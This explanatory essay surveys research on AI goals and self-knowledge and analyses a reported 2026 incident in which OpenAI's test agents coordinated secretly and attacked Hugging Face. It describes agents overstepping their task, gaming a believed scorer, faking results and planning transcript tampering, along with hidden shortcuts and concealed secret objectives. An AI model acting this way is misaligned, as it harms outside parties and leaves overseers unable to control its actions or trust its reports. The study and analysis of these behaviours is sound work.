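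For each square, the probes predicted from which side the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and in which direction it would next push a box off it. Probes given the network's activity did far better than probes given only the board. Across a whole board, the predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. These plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and when a direct route would not work, the network sometimes replaced it with a longer one. The plans improved when the experimenters made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move.

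Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans affected the agent's behaviour by building 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. It normally took the short path. They then altered the network's activity to encode that the agent would never step onto the short path and would step onto the first square of the long one. Depending on which layer of the network they altered, the agent took the long path and finished the puzzle in 90% to 99% of attempts. Random changes of a similar size had the same result in about 30% of attempts. In another 200 levels, they tried to make the agent push a box the long way round, and succeeded in 56% to 81% of attempts.

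This is good evidence that the network acts on an internal plan. The plan also seems to depend on a represented goal, because the agent still brought the boxes to the targets after the experimenters changed its route. But they never changed the goal itself. A more direct test would be to alter the network's representation of a target's location and see whether the agent pushes a box to the wrong square.

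*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how a similar network builds its plans. When the researchers adjusted the network's weights, its plan extended further across the board and it solved the level.

### A language model in a maze

Language models are harder to study in this way, partly because they can do so many things. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a grid written out as text, in which it had to reach a goal square one move at a time. Its moves got worse as the grids became larger and more like mazes, but rotating a grid or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference.

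When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the experimenters removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. The goal of reaching the square therefore predicts most, but not all, of what the model does.

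A probe of the model's activity correctly identified about 70% of the squares. Its estimate of the goal's location was off by less than two steps on average, even on the largest grids. Arghal and colleagues used the probe's results to reconstruct the grid as the model seemed to represent it. About 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one, so the model may often have been heading for the goal but representing the grid inaccurately.

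Some of these mistakes would fit a blurred map by chance, since two of the four moves are often equally good in an open grid. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better overall than they fitted the reconstruction, which suggests that the probe missed some of the model's information about the grid.

Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activity just before the model began its written reasoning, and 66.5% of the time from activity just after it. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. From the earlier activity, the probe predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% (0.25⁵) for guessing.

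The evidence that this information causes the moves is weaker than in Sokoban, and Arghal and colleagues leave the question open. Altering a single layer at the points in the text where the map probe worked had no effect. The moves changed only when the experimenters altered every layer at once, and only at the description of the grid or immediately before the answer.

A model could represent where the goal square is without representing it as somewhere to go. For example, a model that was only describing the grid would still need to represent the square's location. Researchers could help tell these apart by giving the model the same grid with an instruction to avoid the goal square, and looking for activity that changes with the instruction.

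Some language models also plan the words they are about to write. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested five Qwen-3 models on tasks like this, and only those with at least 14 billion parameters consistently succeeded. The smaller models failed even though they contained features that favoured the right answer. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly finds that a probe may detect information about a plan that the model does not use. Even when a model uses such a plan, the plan represents only a word that the model will write a moment later.

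### Describing a learned behaviour

A model may represent a goal without knowing that it has that goal. The most encouraging evidence that models can know such things comes from *Tell me about yourself* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues. It found that fine-tuned models could describe behaviour they had learned from examples, although nobody had trained them to do so. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues reran its three experiments with other models.

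One model learned to prefer gambles, such as an even chance of a large reward, to a smaller but certain reward. Another learned to write code with security flaws. The remaining models learned to play a game in which they had to get a person to say a particular word, such as "ring", without using it themselves or giving away what they were doing. This game comes closest to testing knowledge of a goal, because the model has to work out how to achieve the goal as the conversation develops.

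The experimenters then asked the models whether they preferred risk or safety, whether their code was secure, and which word they wanted the user to say. They counted 100% of the answers about risk as self-aware, 85% of those about code, and 66% and 56% of those about the two words tested in the game.

A very small change to each model was enough. A layer of a network multiplies its input *x* by a large table of numbers, *W*. Bozoukov and colleagues left *W* as it was and added the product of one column of numbers, *B*, and one row, *A*, multiplied by a constant *c*. The layer then computes

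(*W* + *cBA*)*x*

If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, but *A* and *B* together contain only 8,000. Researchers call such an addition an *adapter*. When the experimenters replaced the adapter with a single fixed list of numbers added to the layer's activity, the models still described themselves about as well.

This suggests that the same push towards risk could make a model both choose gambles and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. Its report would be true, but the model need not have noticed anything about itself. We could check this by asking the model about AI assistants in general. If it now describes them all as fond of risk, its answer is not specifically about itself.

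### Self-description without self-knowledge

Blandfort and Pawar used this kind of comparison on models they had not trained to have any special behaviour. They tested six smaller models and three leading ones, and ran the leading models both with and without written reasoning, which made twelve entries in all. Nine evaluations covered behaviour such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

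In one evaluation, for example, the researchers asked exam questions in different subjects and recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back. A model that knows itself should be able to predict in which subjects it gives way most often. Averaged over the models and evaluations, different predictions had the following correlations with what the models did:

| Prediction | Correlation |
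|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, from its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A separate model about it, from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model about itself, from the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model about capable AI agents in general, from the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, from the exact questions | 0.35 |
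| The average behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

More information improved predictions of a model's behaviour, but asking the model about itself did not. When given the exact questions, a model made predictions about itself that fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 and 0.27). Similarity between the models does not explain this, since they behaved very differently in some evaluations. The leading models were not detectably better than the smaller ones at describing themselves.

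Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, the rates they estimated for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they were given only a description of the situation, and 9 points lower when they were given the exact questions.

Blandfort and Pawar think that models, when describing their own behaviour, rely on a picture of AI assistants learned from text, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own choices the way an onlooker would. They also suggest that a model may have difficulty learning how often it gives way, because that rate depends on what it does in each of hundreds of conversations, and the model need not represent the rate internally at any one moment.

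Fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour made them better at some narrow predictions. But the training also changed how the models behaved, so they were partly describing their behaviour before the training.

These results could be compatible with those of Bozoukov and colleagues. Training a model to take risks may give it one strong tendency that affects almost everything it writes about risk, while its ordinary behaviour depends on many details of the situation. The evaluations also tested knowledge of behaviour more than knowledge of goals, and a person can know that they are trying to be honest but still badly misjudge how often they lie.

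### Detecting an artificial thought

Models can sometimes report something about their current internal activity. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added a pattern that stood for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activity. They told the model that they might do this and asked whether it detected an injected thought. It is harder to explain how the model could tell whether they had added anything than how it could name the concept, because adding a pattern for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread".

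At one strength of the pattern, Gemma3-27B reported an injected thought in 10.8% of the trials that contained one and in none of the trials without one. After the researchers removed a part of its activity that makes it refuse requests, it detected 63.8% of the injected thoughts, but also reported one in 7.3% of the trials without any. The researchers suggest that models are less likely to report what they can detect because developers train them to deny having thoughts.

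An earlier version of the same model, before this later training, could not tell whether a concept had been added. It reported one about 40% of the time either way. Later training may therefore give a model some ability to monitor itself while also discouraging it from reporting what it detects, so a denial is weak evidence that it has detected nothing. But detecting a concept that an experimenter has just added does not show that a model can recognise a goal it has been pursuing all along.

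### Willingness to confess

A model may also know its goal and conceal it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to make OpenAI's GPT-4.1 more honest by training it on 770 short conversations. In half, the model gave a false answer to a factual question and admitted this when asked. In the other half, it gave a true answer and confirmed it.

The model then received longer tasks with objectives it was told to keep confidential. In one task, it had to tutor a user while getting them to reveal their email address. In another, it had to organise a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outsider.

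Li and colleagues measured its confessions with an *F1 score*, which combines how many of the secret objectives it admitted with how many of its admissions were true:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The trained model achieved an average F1 score of about 0.98 for admitting secret objectives. A model would get this score if it admitted 96 of 100 secret objectives (a recall of 0.96) and never claimed to have one when it didn't (a precision of 1). The untrained model never confessed and scored 0. With further questions, the researchers got the trained model to reveal between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none for the untrained model.

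This training made the model more willing to disclose its goal, but did not help it discover that goal, which the secret instructions had already stated in words. The training may also have made the model less obedient, since the model followed its developer's instructions over a conflicting user request in 61% of cases, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this lower obedience contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause.

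In another test, the untrained model carried out the tasks, and the trained version answered questions about the transcripts as if it had done the work itself. It was only slightly worse at revealing that there was a secret objective, so the model that confessed did not have to be the one that had pursued the goal.

Training did not reduce how often the model completed its secret objectives, either. Less open discussion of misbehaviour also does not mean less misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, reports that after a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

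### Adapters that put a behaviour into words

It is harder to get a model to report something that it learned from examples and that no prompt mentions. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model, each to behave in a particular way, such as playing down the risk of fire. They then trained a single adapter that, when attached to any of these copies, made the copy describe its own behaviour. They hoped the adapter would also work on copies with behaviours it had not been trained on.

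Researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as promoting a country's interests or deferring too much to users, and not to confess to them. An AI investigator questioned each model with the adapter attached and made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 59% of investigations, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 models correctly described their hidden behaviour at least once.

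The adapter also produced many false reports, often making a model claim one of the behaviours from its training when the model had none of them.

The result most relevant to goals came from a different model, which other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of an automatic grader. It had learned dozens of habits that served this purpose. With the adapter, it reported having 16 of 52 habits, compared with 2 without it, but it never reported trying to score well with the grader.

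Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter brings out an ability the model already has. In one test, an adapter as small as those of Bozoukov and colleagues, attached to a single layer, worked about 69% as well as a full-sized one. This suggests that the information is already inside the model in a form that is easy to put into words. But information can be easy to read without the agent knowing it. A test strip can measure someone's blood sugar, for example, but the person may not know the level until they look at the strip.

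The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the adapter works through the model's own ability to use language. But without the adapter, the model's answers still contradict what it does. Shenoy and colleagues seem to have built an instrument for reading learned behaviour rather than a model that knows its goal, and they do not claim that their method produces introspection in the strict sense.

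Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that the adapter's success was hard to predict. It worked perfectly on a model that inserted French phrases into English answers, but failed completely on one that switched to French after a secret code. They propose training a separate adapter for each model being investigated instead.

The researchers first compare the model's average activity on the examples used to fine-tune it with its activity on ordinary prompts. The difference is a pattern that should correspond to the learned behaviour. They then train an adapter that keeps this pattern active while the model answers general questions about itself. This might make the model start answering in French, so they also train it to keep describing things in ordinary English.

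For each of eight models, 100 questions were asked five times each, and a question counted as a success if any of the five answers was right. The new adapters succeeded on 66% of questions on average, compared with 39% for the earlier adapter. They also reduced the proportion of answers that described a wrong behaviour from 59% to 29%.

The adapter might have been repeating what was in the fine-tuning examples instead of reporting what the model had learned. To check, Kutsyk and Zieliński trained adapters at different points while a model was learning to switch to French. The adapters succeeded on at most 8% of questions before the model had properly learned to switch, and on more than half afterwards. The reports therefore depended on something that had changed inside the model.

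This method is even more clearly an instrument, since the researchers pick out the internal pattern and train the model to speak while that pattern is active. It can still show things that are not obvious from the examples. One model learned to give false answers to trivia questions and then began to lie more widely, and its adapter often produced statements about lying in general. But across three such models, independent raters accepted only about 30% of the reports that an automatic judge had classed as general, so the method is less revealing than it first appeared.

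### Whether a report comes from what it describes

A model's report about its goals can be accurate even if it does not come from whatever drives the model's behaviour. For example, a model might choose gambles for one reason and correctly describe itself as fond of risk because of something else in its training. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether a model's decisions and reports share an internal cause.

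They trained a model to choose between products on behalf of imaginary characters. Each character has a hidden weight, from −100 to 100, for each of five features. The character's score for an option *x* is

*U*(*x*) = Σ *p*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − minᵢ)/(maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the weight for feature *i* and the fraction gives the option's place in that feature's range. Suppose a character choosing a hotel gives noise a weight of −100 and room size a weight of 40, and the hotels are otherwise the same. Hotel A is a fifth of the way up the range for noise and halfway up the range for size, so these features contribute −20 + 20 = 0. Hotel B is halfway up for noise and nine tenths of the way up for size, which gives −50 + 36 = −14. The character should choose A.

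The training data contained only choices, not the weights behind them. The researchers then asked the model, in separate conversations, how much each feature had mattered. They had drawn the weights at random, so the model could not have guessed them from common sense. After 1,000 steps of training, the model's choices fitted the hidden weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports matched its choices only weakly (0.25). After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to report its preferences accurately without being trained to do so, but much later than it learned to act on them. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose well without learning to report accurately.

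Atkinson and colleagues next trained 32 pairs of adapters, each pair for one new character. Both adapters in a pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. For every adapter, they estimated how much each part contributed to the choices and to the reports. They compared the two sets of estimates using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if the sets have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common.

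Suppose an adapter has only three parts, which contribute 3, 1 and 0 to choices. If they contribute 3, 0 and 1 to reports, the similarity is (3×3 + 1×0 + 0×1)/(√10 × √10) = 0.9. If they contribute 0, 1 and 3 instead, it is 0.1. In the experiment, the similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

These contributions are estimates, so the researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the adapter on the other. Recovering the same share of an adapter's effect took 8 to 12 times fewer parts in the accurate reporters. This supports the idea that accurate reports drew on the same parts of the adapter as the choices.

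The test does not need a separate check on whether the report is true, so it could be useful when nobody can observe the behaviour the report describes. For now, it can only distinguish groups of models, because the scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters overlap. Atkinson and colleagues warn that a low score is not strong evidence against an individual model. A model with a low score might still report accurately through a process unrelated to its decisions.

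It is also unclear how far these reports are about the model itself, because the prompts ask it to imagine being someone such as Prometheus and to choose a hotel. An actor can explain what Hamlet wants without learning anything about their own goals. To test whether a model knows its own goal, researchers would need to train a goal into it, then see whether it can name the goal, consider a reason against it and change what it does as a result.

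## How to judge an AI system's behaviour

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer customers, and the agent tells someone that the deadline for returning a coat has passed when three days are left. The shop's manager wants to know whether this will happen again, and an engineer wants to know why it happened. The customer says the agent lied. Each needs to establish something different about the agent's goals.

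### Matching the claim to the evidence

The manager only needs a goal that fits the agent's answers. If they fit the goal of keeping refunds low, the manager can expect more false deadlines. But the same answers may also fit an agent that always quotes 14 days because most of the shop's goods have that deadline, although coats have 30 days. To tell the two apart, the manager could ask about goods with a 7-day deadline. An agent that keeps refunds low should not quote more than 7 days, whereas one that always quotes 14 will offer refunds the shop does not owe.

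A test is useful only if the possible goals would lead to different behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. No route is better than any other for getting cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese may look the same as one wandering at random. A common mistake in prediction is to skip tests that separate the possible goals and assume that a goal that fits in familiar conditions will also fit in new ones, as with the CoinRun agent, which seemed to want the coin until the experimenters moved it.

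The customer's accusation that the shop's agent lied requires more than a fitted goal. Deceiving someone ordinarily means trying to make them believe something you think is false. A harmless insect with a poisonous butterfly's markings misleads birds in a looser sense, because the markings have that function, but the insect isn't trying to do anything. Whether the agent lied therefore depends on what it took to be true about the deadline as well as on what it was trying to achieve.

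Behaviour alone often cannot separate the two. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes how to work out what an agent believes when we already know what it wants. Suppose an agent has to treat patients who have one of two infections, and it cannot tell which. Drug A works only on the first infection and drug B only on the second. An experimenter varies the probability that a patient has the first infection, tells the agent what it is, and finds that the agent switches from B to A when it reaches 0.4. If the agent wants to cure as many patients as possible, the drugs must seem equally good to it at that point:

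0.4*a* = 0.6*b*

Here *a* is how often the agent expects drug A to cure the first infection, and *b* is how often it expects drug B to cure the second. So *a* must be 1.5 times *b*. For example, the agent might think A works 90% of the time and B 60%.

But an agent that thought the drugs were equally effective would switch at the same point if it cared 1.5 times as much about curing the first infection.

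In the same way, the shop's agent may know the right deadline and want to save the shop money, or it may want to help and have the deadline wrong. The engineer could show it the returns policy, which should lead it to correct itself if it made an honest mistake. The engineer could also run a version of the devaluation test by telling the agent that the shop no longer minds paying refunds. If the false deadlines then stop, the agent was probably giving them to save money. A more direct test would be to look for the correct date in the agent's internal activity and alter that activity.

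An engineer should not judge an agent by one striking transcript. If the agent once wrote "tell them it has expired" in its reasoning, that is a good reason to investigate. But the engineer should also find out how many transcripts someone searched to find this one, whether anything in the agent's instructions suggested lying, and how often the agent writes such things when it has nothing to gain.

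Some philosophers would ask for more before blaming the agent or accepting its promise to do better. Blame seems to assume that the agent could have recognised a reason against what it was doing and acted on it. An agent making a promise also has to know what it is committing itself to. The best evidence of these abilities would be that the agent can name its goal, responds to an objection and then behaves differently without being reminded. An apology is much weaker evidence, because an agent that keeps no memory of the conversation may give the next customer the same false date.

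Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, proposes three necessary conditions for an AI system to be a person: agency, an ability to represent what others think, and self-awareness. Ward finds the evidence inconclusive on whether current systems meet them. A self-aware system might reflect on its aims and change them, an ability that the most demanding view of rationality also focuses on.

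An agent's answers to questions about its goals are not enough to establish whether it has a particular goal. It is particularly easy to mistake a denial for proof that it does not. GPT-4.1 denied its secret objectives until researchers trained it to confess, and introspection adapters often produced false confessions.

### The dispute over scheming

Claims about an AI system's goals matter most when those goals may conflict with its developers'. Researchers call it *scheming* when a system secretly and strategically pursues such a goal. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe, for example, became famous for signing "water" and then "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have noticed some water and then a bird, and one anecdote is not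 enough to determine which.

Summerfield and colleagues warn that people who study scheming could repeat the mistakes of 1970s research on ape language by reading human traits into AI systems, relying on anecdotes and working without a clear theory. Their criticism is of the evidence, and it does not show that AI systems never scheme. Better experiments could answer it, for instance by counting how often a system appears to scheme when it has no reason to.

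Rajcic and Søgaard's deeper objection is that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One measure they discuss scores a system by how well we can predict its choices if we assume it maximises some quantity. Someone has to choose that quantity, and there are always more precise alternatives. A tennis player who wins a match may have wanted to win it, to win it by a certain margin or to win it within an hour. A mouse that heads for some cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just something to eat.

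Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system raises similar problems. One method trains a program to recognise goal-directed networks from their internal activity, using examples that differ in how often the networks received feedback in training. Its developers assume that rarer feedback makes a network more goal-directed. If they are wrong, the program will have learned to recognise something else. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness only shows how well a particular model fits a system.

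List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks that if we can explain a system well by treating it as an agent, this is evidence that it is one, especially if we cannot explain it well otherwise. In the same way, the fact that gravity explains so much is evidence that it exists. Dennett holds that being usefully predictable in this way is what makes something an agent. List treats it as a sign of agency, just as a driving licence is a sign that someone can drive but is not the ability itself.

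List's argument is better at showing that a system has goals than at showing exactly which goals it has. "Wants to win" and "wants to win within an hour" may predict the same behaviour in a tennis match, though watching the player in a match that has already lasted two hours could help us tell them apart. Some vagueness is harmless, since it can be true that the shop's agent is trying to keep refunds low even if there is no fact about exactly how low. Rajcic and Søgaard give good reasons to distrust a single score for goal-directedness, but their examples do not show that every claim about a system's goals is arbitrary.

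List also sets out conditions for free will, which many people consider necessary for moral responsibility. The system must act on something like beliefs and desires, have alternatives to choose from and control what it does. He says a system controls its actions if its goals and beliefs make the difference to them. The shop's agent controls its false answer if it would not have given that answer without the goal of saving money, and would also have given it in similar conversations where it had the goal. The engineer's experiments could test both claims.

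List points out that judges distinguish a planned crime from harm caused while sleepwalking, but do not ask whether a defendant could have broken the laws of nature. An AI system could meet List's conditions without being aware of its goals, so anyone who thinks blame requires this awareness will need further evidence.

Behaviour is also harder to judge when a system is not acting alone. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the usual measures ignore how agents influence one another. If two mice are competing for some cheese and one walks away, the other has to judge whether its rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents influenced one another on a much larger scale.

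### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each AI agent had to extract a hidden piece of text, called a flag, from a target program by exploiting one particular weakness. The instructions ruled out other methods, but the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. They report that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

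By then, the agents had found a way to calculate their flags without breaking into the targets. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had got each flag. Many hoped to learn how the scorer worked from material on Hugging Face so that they could fool it. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had.

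This mistake is evidence that the agents represented a goal. If we knew only that their behaviour served the goal of passing the test, we would expect them to submit their flags and stop. Their actions make sense only given what they believed about the scorer. They also seemed to notice when a method was not helping. One agent that coordinated much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the targets. It seemed to lose interest in the attack after other agents looked for a connection and found none.

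However, the investigators could not run the main model involved, so they could not test what it would have done if it had believed that only the flag mattered. They also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts. These agents ran on one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators warn that its summaries may be too charitable.

The records are much stronger evidence that the agents tried to cheat on a test than that they were scheming against their developers. At least 20% of the agents studied expressed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked results, all apparently from small tests. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to avoid detection by people, though they could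 not rule out having missed clearer ones.

Levine writes that the goal of hacking Hugging Face came from another AI agent and not from any human. One agent did start the search for a way into restricted data on the site, and no human seems to have suggested it. But the goal's origin does not explain why so many other agents joined. The investigators had AI agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive each. Of these, 97 were labelled as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Nobody checked these labels closely, but they suggest that most of the agents joined because the attack seemed to serve a goal they already had.

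### Whose goal it was

Samuel, who thought that a machine's intentions always come from its programmer, would presumably trace the attack back to OpenAI. The company did give the agents the goal of solving their tasks, and in its technical report it calls their actions an unintended byproduct of trying to solve them. But OpenAI had told the agents not to use other methods, so Samuel would have to say that a company can intend something it told its agents not to do. Searle could avoid this by saying that nobody had the goal of getting into Hugging Face, and that the agents only behaved as if they had it.

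Some people, including Dickinson, hold that an agent must represent a goal to have it. On this view, every agent that represented getting into Hugging Face as a way to learn about the scorer, and acted on this, had the goal of getting in, no matter who suggested it. Similarly, if someone joins a burglary because a friend proposed it, both of them want to get into the house.

Dennett would ask which goal best predicts what happened, and the answer may differ between one agent and the group. Some agents agreed to experiments that were almost certain to make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. This fits the goal of finding a way for the group to fool the scorer, but not the goal of passing one's own test. An observer could therefore attribute the first goal to the group without deciding what each agent wanted.

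On the most demanding view, we also need to ask whether the agents knew their own goals. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical. One decided that it was malicious and didn't take part. Another asked the group whether it should email a researcher to request access to a dataset, but dropped the idea after a different agent objected that this would mean manipulating someone outside the test. So at least in their written reasoning, some agents could name a goal, consider a reason against it and change what they did.

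Such concerns rarely made much difference, though. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, but continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

One agent seems to have kept a promise. It had agreed to an experiment that would probably ruin its own chances, and then tried to put it off for two hours. After another agent urged it to honour its commitment, it weighed its reluctance against fairness to the others and appears to have gone ahead. This is close to what Korsgaard means by committing to an end despite temptation. But the evidence is a single transcript, and a model that has learned from human writing may reason about promises as people do without being bound by them. To find out whether the promise affected what the agent did, researchers would need to compare agents that had made one with similar agents that had not.

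It seems best to say that OpenAI set the goal of solving the tasks and that the agents themselves adopted the attack as a means to that goal. There is fairly good evidence that the agents represented what they were trying to achieve. It is much less clear whether any of them knew it in the sense that would justify blame.

### Responsibility without intention

Hugging Face's systems were compromised whichever of these positions is correct. The law can often decide who should pay for harm without asking whether anyone intended it. Under *strict liability*, a company that stores explosives may have to pay for the damage from a blast even if it was careful. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, has drafted a model bill that would apply strict liability to the development of the most powerful AI systems. The institute argues that victims cannot be expected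 to prove carelessness or a defect when only a few developers have access to the evidence.

Other proposals focus on what the developer did. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill described in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), would classify AI systems as products and make developers liable for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A court would have to examine the developer's precautions, but not the system's goals.

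*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, proposed by three members of the US House of Representatives, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The bill is a discussion draft and may still change. "Unintended" most naturally means that the developer did not intend the action. If so, a court could find that OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, and hold it liable, without deciding whether the agents intended the attack.

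According to MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*, California's legislature has approved a bill that would stop developers from defending themselves in a civil case by claiming that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

But some rules depend on what a system was doing. A July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The Frontier Act*) lists as critical safety incidents some cases where a model uses "deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. Sponsors have since revised the bill. Anyone applying this wording would have to decide whether "deceptive" means that the model was trying to mislead its developer or that the technique was likely to. Likelihood is easier to establish than intent, but a test based on it might also cover a model that misled its developer by mistake.

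Making a developer pay also does not explain what went wrong. The agents' instructions prohibited what they did, so engineers cannot simply find the instruction that caused the attack and remove it, as they should be able to if the agents were "only programmed". To understand the attack, engineers need to know about the impossible tasks, the agents' false belief about the scorer and their influence on one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* reports that the company first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Better security might have contained those strategies, but it would not have stopped the models from trying them.

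Saying that the AI "decided" to attack leaves out the decisions that people made. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, with some safeguards switched off, and gave many of them tasks they could not complete. Agents had already broken into one of its internal systems in June. OpenAI paused some of its tests in early July, made changes and restarted them within days. During the attack, a handful of agents considered alerting a human, but none tried to, and some wrote that they had no way to do it. They might not have used a reporting channel, but OpenAI was responsible for providing one.
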